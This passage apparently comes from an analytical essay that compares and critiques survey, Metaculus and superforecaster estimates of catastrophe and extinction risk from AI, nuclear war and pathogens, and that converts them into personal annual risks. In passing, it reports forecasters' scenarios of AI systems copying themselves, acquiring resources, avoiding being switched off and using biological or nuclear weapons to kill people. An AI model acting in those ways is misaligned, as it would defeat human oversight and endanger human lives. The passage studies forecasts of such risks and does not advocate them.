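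That last result is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few high answers can raise. It also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), similarly found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety.

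A different audience can give a very different estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard survey that adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, and its median was between 40% and 60%. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, and the survey had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Plotting the two results as one series would make it look as if the risk had tripled between 2023 and 2026, when mainly the people and the wording had changed.

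The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey would be a fairer continuation, but its results were still unpublished in March 2026. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) have put the chance that the next median will be above 5% at 69%.

### The MIT study and its threshold

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher estimates for a much shorter period. Between September and November 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

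They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as before. In the other, they also take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

| Kind of risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
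| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, lists this finding first among its takeaways, before it explains what "catastrophic" means, so a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of mass death.

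The threshold is more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in any of eight other areas. A total surveillance state, the collapse of democracy worldwide, or a power failure across several countries would qualify. One very expensive series of cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

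The 21.5% probability for dangerous capabilities is about 4.7% a year when spread over five years. A person's annual risk of death would then be 0.0006% if every catastrophe killed exactly a million people (about 0.012% of humanity), 4.7% if every catastrophe killed everyone, and zero if all the harm were financial. The study cannot narrow this range because the experts gave one probability for all ten areas of harm together, with no separate probability for deaths.

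Adding up the 24 probabilities would introduce further error because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate this combined chance and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

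The study also describes its figures as expert beliefs rather than frequencies checked against events. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, which may have attracted the people most worried about those risks, and only 34 had expertise in environmental harm. The study is more useful for comparing the two scenarios. The experts thought practical measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which suggests that forecasters should state their assumptions about precautions.

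### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such probabilities altogether. They say a government needs to justify its policies to the people they burden. A ban on releasing powerful AI models openly, for instance, would hurt companies and researchers who benefit from open models. A probability can support such a policy only if a sceptic has some reason to believe it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible reasons.

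Forecasters can estimate a risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

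The second possible reason is a reliable theory. Asteroids have never caused human extinction either, but physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. The closest equivalent for AI is a comparison between computers and the brain, like Cotra's. Narayanan and Kapoor find its assumptions much weaker than those for asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

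The remaining basis for these forecasts is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting extinction. A correct forecast of extinction could never be scored, because nobody would be alive to do it, and forecasters who overestimate rare risks lose very little under ordinary scoring rules.

They illustrate the last point with two imaginary forecasters who answer different questions, about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they answer 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take around 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

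Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Logarithmic scoring adds to this bias because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

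Some prominent forecasters acknowledge that their own estimates have little basis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates ranging from 10–20%, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also cover different outcomes, from extinction to a loss of control over society.

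### Replies

AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess how dangerous a technology is when they decide whether to regulate it or leave it alone. Explicit guesses from thousands of researchers may be a better basis for that decision than the unstated assumptions of whoever makes it.

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 per person a year and the government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. The measure is worth its cost if it lowers each person's annual risk of death by at least 0.001 percentage points ($100 divided by $10 million). A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the reduction were smaller. If the measure would halve the risk of death from AI, the government is acting as if that risk were below 0.002% a year.

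This reply shows that a government needs some view of the probability, but it doesn't show that the survey's 5% is correct. The government's decision implies only an upper limit on the probability. That limit also depends on how well the measure would work, something the researchers surveyed have no special knowledge of.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid the need to estimate the risk by recommending policies that would help whatever its size, even if it is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support their confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A policy that works across the whole range would also have to work if the risk were high. In the essay, they had already argued that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's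 freedom. That principle determines who has to produce the evidence, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

The argument about scoring is weaker than it looks. Most of the 100 million questions are necessary only because the two forecasters answer different questions, and because 99% of the events are too likely for the 1% floor to matter. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. The better forecaster then gains about 0.0025 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

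N = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

A large forecasting platform could ask that many questions and find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. It still cannot find out whether someone who is accurate about rare political or economic events is also accurate about AI, so this part of the objection stands.

The lack of past cases also affects the estimates for nuclear war and large man-made epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between these risks and AI is one of degree. Nuclear forecasters have real crises to study and a weapon whose effects they understand, while AI forecasters are judging systems that nobody has built. The lack of a reference class is therefore a reason to give the AI line a wider range than the nuclear one, but anyone who deletes the AI line for that reason should consider deleting the nuclear line too.

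Another reader of the essay pointed out that AI forecasts lack a clear "no action" baseline, a problem that the replies do not solve. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody deflects it, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the technology and still give different probabilities because they assume different amounts of safety work. The MIT study's two scenarios partly address this, although its experts may each have imagined different measures.

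Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasting only when it is used for public policy. They accept it as research and agree that it may help private decision-makers, which would include someone comparing their own chances of dying from AI and from other causes. For that purpose, an AI line based on surveys is acceptable if its label identifies the people surveyed and the outcome they were asked about.

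## Metaculus forecasts by cause since 2018

The surveys of AI researchers and nuclear experts covered different outcomes. In October 2018, Tamay Besiroglu opened the Ragnarök series, a set of questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus that applied one definition of catastrophe to AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change and nanotechnology. The series comes closest to what the reader of the 2022 chart asked for, because every cause has the same thresholds and forecasters can revise their answers at any time before 2100.

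### How the questions fit together

The headline question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any period of five years or less before 2100. For each cause, a second question is whether it will be responsible if such a catastrophe happens, and a third is whether a catastrophe from that cause would reduce the population by at least 95%. Besiroglu calls this last outcome "near extinction" and allows 25 years for it to happen.

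Multiplying the answers gives a probability for each cause:

chance of a catastrophe from a cause = chance of any catastrophe × share due to that cause

chance of near extinction from it = chance of a catastrophe from that cause × chance that it kills 95%

In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 35%. One reading of the question about AI's share of that risk was 25%, and forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people. Multiplying the first two figures gives an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and multiplying all three gives a 2.6% chance of near extinction from AI.

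### Readings from 2019 to 2023

*Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) reported early results. The crowd's forecasts that year put the chance of near extinction by 2100 at 9.2%, including 7.3 percentage points from AI.

Besiroglu, posting as Tamay, published a table of results by cause in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) and replaced it in June 2022 and again in September 2023. An audio version of the post still includes the original table from February 2021. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the second is the chance of near extinction.

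| Cause | February 2021 | 19 June 2022 | 24 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99% / 1.88% | 3.06% / 1.56% | 6.16% / 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 4.18% / 0.29% | 1.87% / 0.06% | 2.86% / 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% / 0.17% | 2.21% / 0.07% | 1.52% / 0.07% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% / 0.02% | 0.51% / 0.01% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% / – | 0.17% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.01% |
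| Natural pandemics | – | 0.51% / – | 0.62% / – |
| Other risks | – | 1.36% / 0.11% | 1.52% / 0.13% |

All five causes in the first table had lower probabilities of catastrophe by June 2022. The probability for nuclear war more than halved, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the headline forecast fell, which lowers every row because each cause's probability is a share of it. New questions about natural pandemics and other risks may also have drawn probability away from the original five.

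By September 2023, however, the probability for AI had doubled and the probability for nuclear war had risen by half, while the probability for biotechnology had fallen by almost a third. A change in the headline forecast would have moved all three in the same direction, so forecasters must have changed their minds about the individual causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this period, which may explain part of the rise for AI.

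### From a catastrophe to a death

On the 2023 figures, an AI catastrophe is 2.2 times as likely as a nuclear one. This ratio doesn't measure how much more likely a person is to die from one than the other, because the questions give the share of people killed only within two bands, 10–95% and 95–100%. The bands are still enough to calculate limits on the personal risk.

Over the 76.3 years that remained until 2100, the 6.16% probability of an AI catastrophe is equivalent to 0.083% a year, and the 3.39% probability of near extinction to 0.045% a year. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.038% a year for AI catastrophes that kill between 10% and 95% of people.

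The lowest possible personal risk assumes that every event kills the smallest share its band allows:

0.045% × 0.95 + 0.038% × 0.10 = 0.047% a year

The highest assumes the largest share:

0.045% × 1 + 0.038% × 0.95 = 0.081% a year

| Cause | Annual risk of a catastrophe | Annual risk of near extinction | Personal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.083% | 0.045% | 0.047–0.081% |
| Nuclear war | 0.038% | 0.0008% | 0.0045–0.036% |
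| Biotechnology | 0.020% | 0.0009% | 0.0028–0.019% |
| Other risks | 0.020% | 0.0017% | 0.0035–0.019% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.008% | – | 0.0008–0.008% |

AI's lowest value is 1.3 times nuclear war's highest, and its highest is 18 times nuclear war's lowest. AI is therefore the more likely cause of death on these forecasts, but the margin is uncertain, and most of the uncertainty comes from nuclear war. Forecasters thought more than half of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, which determines much of the estimated share of people killed, but they expected only 2% of nuclear catastrophes to kill that many.

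Evidence from outside Metaculus can narrow the range. Xia and colleagues estimated that a US–Russia nuclear war would kill roughly 63% of people. If nuclear catastrophes short of near extinction killed that share on average, a person's annual risk of dying from nuclear war would be about 0.024%. AI would then be 1.9 to 3.4 times as likely as nuclear war to kill a given person.

The limits are slightly rough because the questions measure population rather than deaths. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so if births continued as usual, a 10% fall within five years would require extra deaths equal to about 14% of humanity. Fewer extra deaths would be needed if births collapsed.

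If the risk is spread evenly over time, the AI range comes to between 1.4% and 2.4% over thirty years. The 2022 chart's 3.7% is above this range, and its 5.3% for ordinary causes is more than twice the range's upper limit. For natural pandemics, the upper limit of the forecasts is a quarter of the 0.032% a year from Madhav and colleagues' simulations, partly because the 10% threshold leaves out smaller pandemics.

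### A fixed end date

Every question in the series ends in 2100, which was 81 years away when the series opened and 74 years away by October 2025. The table shows forecasts for the headline question on different dates, converted to annual risk over the years remaining. They come from a comment on Besiroglu's post, a list by the pseudonymous writer Arepo (2024), a comment on Dickens's *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (2025), and Metaculus itself in October 2024, August 2025 and October 2025.

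| Estimate date | Catastrophe by 2100 | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 24% | 0.35% |
| March 2024 | 36% | 0.59% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 0.47% |
| July 2025 | 35% | 0.58% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0.58% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 0.58% |

So far the shrinking period has made little difference. A forecast that stayed at 35% from 2018 to 2025 would imply a rise in annual risk from 0.53% to 0.58%. But in January 2090, the same forecast would imply an annual risk of 4.2%.

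The opposite mistake is to read a falling forecast as a falling risk. If the annual risk stayed at 0.58%, an accurate headline forecast would still fall to 25% by 2050 and 13.5% by 2075. Converting each forecast to an annual risk avoids both mistakes, as long as forecasters lower their answers as the years pass. The correct reduction is currently about 0.4 percentage points a year, and a forecaster who answers in round numbers could easily omit it for a decade. A question asked every year about the next ten years would not need this correction.

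The conversion also spreads the risk evenly up to 2100. Metaculus has companion questions about timing that could be used to estimate how the risk changes over the century. One is *If there is a biotechnological or bioengineered organism catastrophe this century* (2019), where the estimated date is March 2052. If that is the median date, half of the biotechnology risk falls before it. The 1.52% forecast from September 2023 would then become about 0.027% a year until March 2052 and 0.016% a year afterwards, instead of 0.020% throughout. But only 38 people had answered the question.

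### Two ways of combining forecasts

The 2021–2023 figures by cause and the headline readings cannot be plotted on the same line, because Metaculus combined forecasts differently for each. Besiroglu's tables use the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records on settled questions. The headline readings are the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

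The estimates depend heavily on the method used. In May 2021 the Community Prediction for the headline question was 24%, while the causes in Besiroglu's table added up to about 14%. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that the Metaculus Prediction for the headline question was above 14% but below the Community Prediction. Anyone who switched from one method to the other in 2023 would see an increase even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

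*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by another Metaculus employee, explains that the Metaculus Prediction also "extremises" forecasts, pushing them towards 0% or 100%. This may be why climate change ended up at 0.00% in 2023. The analysis found that the Metaculus Prediction was usually the more accurate of the two on questions with known answers. That is a reason to prefer it for elections, but no question about 2100 has an answer yet, and extremising could seriously distort a series of small probabilities.

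The Metaculus Prediction was also harder to get. In 2021, users needed a certain standing on the site and had to spend its internal currency to see it for an open question. Later, christian's *Updates to Metaculus API* announced that, in preparation for a new version of the site, both predictions would move within the site's data feed and the Community Prediction would be renamed there. Anyone collecting the figures automatically would have had to rewrite their program.

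The following table therefore uses only Community Predictions. It combines the 35% headline forecast from October 2025 with the forecast shares for AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology and other risks. The share forecasts are undated, so the results are approximate.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Chance that it kills 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 | 8.8% | 30% |
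| Biotechnology | 23% | 222 | 8.1% | 7% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 7.7% | 5% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 | 3.5% | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | 3.2% | – |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 175 | 1.1% | 49% |

AI still ranks first, but only narrowly. The same steps as before give a personal risk of 0.043–0.12% a year from AI, 0.018–0.11% from biotechnology and 0.015–0.10% from nuclear war. AI could be anywhere from less than half to eight times as likely as nuclear war to kill a person. Unlike the 2023 table, these readings don't show which of the two is the greater risk to a person.

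AI's lower limit depends mainly on the forecast chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% of people. That forecast fell from 68% with 226 forecasters to 45% with 241 and then 30% with 304. At 68%, the lower limit would be 0.083% a year instead of 0.043%. The corresponding forecast for nuclear war was 5% both in early 2021 and in a later reading with 196 forecasters.

Forecasters also disagreed widely. When 384 people had forecast AI's share, the median was 30% and Metaculus displayed a range of 10% to 66.6%. For the headline question, the displayed range in August 2025 was 10% to 60%, so the movements between 30% and 36% in the previous table are small compared with the differences between forecasters.

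### Different forecasters on different questions

The shares in the last table add up to 113%, and an earlier set added up to 132%. If there were only one catastrophe, with one cause, the shares should add up to 100%. Dividing each share by 1.13 would bring the total in the last table to 100% and lower the AI figure from 8.8% to 7.8%.

Some of the excess could be legitimate. A commenter on Besiroglu's post pointed out that there could be more than one catastrophe before 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. Forecasters may also count one event twice if AI helps someone make a pathogen. But much of the excess probably arises because each question has its own group of forecasters and, as Metaculus' FAQ explains, medians from separate questions do not have to add up to 100%. The site also has a multiple-choice format whose probabilities do add up to 100%, and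 it would suit the question about causes better.

The mismatch makes it risky to subtract one forecast from another. In May 2021, Benjamin Todd noticed that the forecasts for named causes added up to about 14%, the same as what he took to be the Metaculus forecast for any catastrophe. He asked whether this left almost no room for unknown dangers. Other commenters advised against that conclusion because different people had answered the questions. Todd suggested asking about unlisted causes directly, and Besiroglu opened a question on "other risks" that December. The forecast was 20.6%, which is far from negligible, but only 33 people contributed to it.

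### Points that nobody will collect

Metaculus rewards accurate forecasters with points and a public record, but these give little incentive on a question that closes in 2100. One user joked that the best strategy was to give the lowest possible probability of extinction, since the forecaster would score well if humanity survived and nobody would be left to care otherwise. Linch, a commenter on Besiroglu's post, thought forecasters took such remarks quite seriously and warned readers not to rely too heavily on the site's long-range forecasts.

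Another commenter, Pablo, replied that the strategy benefits forecasters only if they are alive in 2100, Metaculus still exists, and they still care about the points. He put the chance of all three at about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the expected reward. He accepted that the strategy could be tempting for questions that end sooner.

Pablo's reply is convincing about deliberate gaming, and the forecasts support it. If many people had followed the strategy on the headline question, its median would not be 35%. The incentive is also weaker on that question than for extinction, since most people could survive a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity and check the scores. But by the same calculation, a careful forecaster who spends a week on the question can expect practically the same reward as someone who spends ten seconds.

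Metaculus annuls a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, so nobody receives a score. If that rule applies to the questions about each cause's share, the headline forecast of 35% implies a 65% chance that they will never be scored.

Forecasters also get no feedback on these questions to learn from. Dickens cites an analysis that found Metaculus forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. He also quotes Linch as saying that one of Linch's own comments had arguably moved the crowd's estimate by about 10%. The forecasts can therefore change because of a persuasive comment as well as news about the danger.

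### Old totals under new tables

Besiroglu updated the table in 2023 but left statements from earlier versions in the surrounding text. The text gives a total probability of about 17% for a catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction, assuming that the causes are independent. Under the same assumption, the 2023 table gives 12.2% and 3.7%. The 1.9% matches the June 2022 table, but the 17% doesn't match any of the three versions of the table. The text also describes nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, which was true in the February 2021 table but not in either later one.

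Copying can introduce further errors. Arepo's list from March 2024 shows a 36% chance that the population falls by 10% before 2100, but about a 48% chance that AI is developed by then and kills more than 95% of people. The second event would almost certainly involve the first, so it can hardly be more likely. Perhaps Arepo copied a forecast that assumed an AI catastrophe, or the arrival of AGI, and left out the assumption.

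Dickens criticises Metaculus's forecasts as contradictory because one question put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, while the Ragnarök series implied either a 12.16% or a 3.66% chance of a population decline of more than 95%. A commenter replied that these are different events. By then the extinction forecast was 0.5%, and multiplying the headline question's forecast by a 10% chance that any catastrophe would kill 95% of people gave 3.5%. These two figures are consistent if about one in seven such declines ends in extinction.

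The 12.16% may also describe a different event from the one Dickens names. In the September 2023 table, the probabilities in the catastrophe column combine to exactly 12.16% if the causes are independent, and those in the near-extinction column add up to 3.66%. If Dickens's numbers came from this table, 12.16% is the chance of losing 10% of the population, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing it with the chance of losing everyone.

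## Expert and superforecaster panels from 2022 to 2026

Metaculus users answer only the questions that interest them, which is one reason Metaculus's forecasts by cause don't add up. Panel organisers can choose who takes part, ask everyone the same questions and pay them to think carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the nuclear and biological surveys described earlier, has run two such panels covering both AI and other catastrophes, in 2022 and 2026.

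### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

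The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' answers well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but the method directly rewards only knowledge of other people's opinions.

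The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives medians from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
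| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 1% |

For any cause, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

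The institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios between their extinction forecasts were similar. The AI experts' forecast of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from nuclear war, a commenter on the announcement cites an expert median of 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

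### AI or nuclear war

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to kill a given person therefore depends on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction.

Suppose one forecaster had given all four medians. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 10% of people, a person's risk of death by 2100 would be 0.56% from AI and 0.47% from nuclear war. If each killed nearly everyone, the risks would be 2.1% and 4%. Nuclear war is the greater danger if the average share killed is the same for both causes and exceeds about 14%. But an AI catastrophe could well be deadlier on average, so the tournament doesn't establish which risk is greater.

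In the written arguments that Hadshar summarises, sceptics of extinction from AI said that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others answered that an AI system could use biological weapons, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has thought of, and might need to succeed only once.

The 2022 chart gave a 3.7% risk of death from AI by 2052. The superforecasters put even the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, a fifth of that. Under the same assumptions as above, the AI experts' forecasts imply a personal risk of between 1.5% and 5% by 2050, and the chart's figure falls within that range.

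### Four months of discussion

Few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong, than if they patiently weigh clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range but not short-range forecasts, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

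In comments on the announcement, some participants blame the format. They describe hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and teams of about a dozen people, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and gradually lost motivation. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

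The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether poor conversation was the main reason the groups disagreed by having 22 people with opposing views on AI discuss it in more depth. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* introduces this follow-up study, and the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, discusses it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in his view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but the gap between their estimates barely narrowed.

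The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. Learning the answer to the best single question they found would reduce the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar evaluator had found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but they gave this finding only about a 1% chance.

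Despite the gap, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. They also gave similar answers, 40% and 30%, for the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years. Such outcomes included extinction, or the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. On a chart of risk by year, two people who nearly agree about the next millennium could draw very different lines for this century.

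The estimates also depend on who took part. According to a passage from the tournament report that a commenter quotes, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community with a long-standing interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so recruiting more worried people would raise the estimates for all of these risks.

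### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

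In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to give an estimate close to whatever number they have just seen. The examples may have pulled answers down, but the original question may also have pulled them up, because everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. A commenter on the announcement proposed testing them separately by giving one group rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds.

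The public's estimate of AI risk depends on whether the survey asks for a percentage or odds, which is a serious problem for a chart that compares judged risks with risks calculated from past events. The risk of death from an asteroid, calculated from past impacts, is the same in either format, so the format of the survey question determines whether AI ranks above or below asteroids. Over about 78 years, the percentage estimate of 2% comes to an annual risk of 1 in 3,900, about 700 times the 1 in 2.7 million estimated earlier for death from an asteroid impact. The odds estimate of 1 in 30 million comes to an annual risk of 1 in 2.3 billion, which makes an asteroid about 870 times as likely as AI to kill a person.

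Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, suggested that most experts already had a view on the numbers and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. But the institute had not run the experiment on either group. A commenter also pointed out that even a much smaller effect would matter. For example, a thousandfold drop would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

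Some of the superforecasters' answers can be checked against estimates based on the past record. They gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year, which is below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit of 1 in 870,000. They gave a 1% chance of a natural pandemic killing more than 10% of people over the same period. That is about 0.013% a year, a little under half of what Marani and colleagues' curve gives when extrapolated to pandemics of that size. Superforecasters can evidently give small percentages when the evidence supports them, though they may have looked up the published figures, and no comparable record existed for AI.

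### Disagreement within the groups

Individual answers varied widely, which a median does not show. Some of the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 answered zero. Among the rest, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal.

titotal compares this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about the country can still be sure that it has fewer than a billion people and more than a few thousand, so the guess can be wrong only by so much. The probability of an unprecedented event has no such floor, and a person who is wrong about it can be wrong by a factor of a million.

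Probability estimates can be too high or too low. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The geological estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Long chains of reasoning can make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones, and Trump won the nomination.

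As a commenter on the announcement explained, the 95% confidence intervals in the tournament report show how precisely the survey located each group's median, not how unsure the forecasters were or how much they disagreed. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the interval is only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Using these intervals as error bars on a chart would make the AI estimates look far more certain than they are. A band covering the middle half of the individual answers would be less misleading.

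### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts. If one group had proved much better at forecasting, its long-range forecasts might deserve more weight. For the AI questions, the table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

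| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. They also overestimated progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected technology in general to move faster.

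Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public sample. But the typical individual did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians were still only slightly better than predicting no change and no better than extending the trend.

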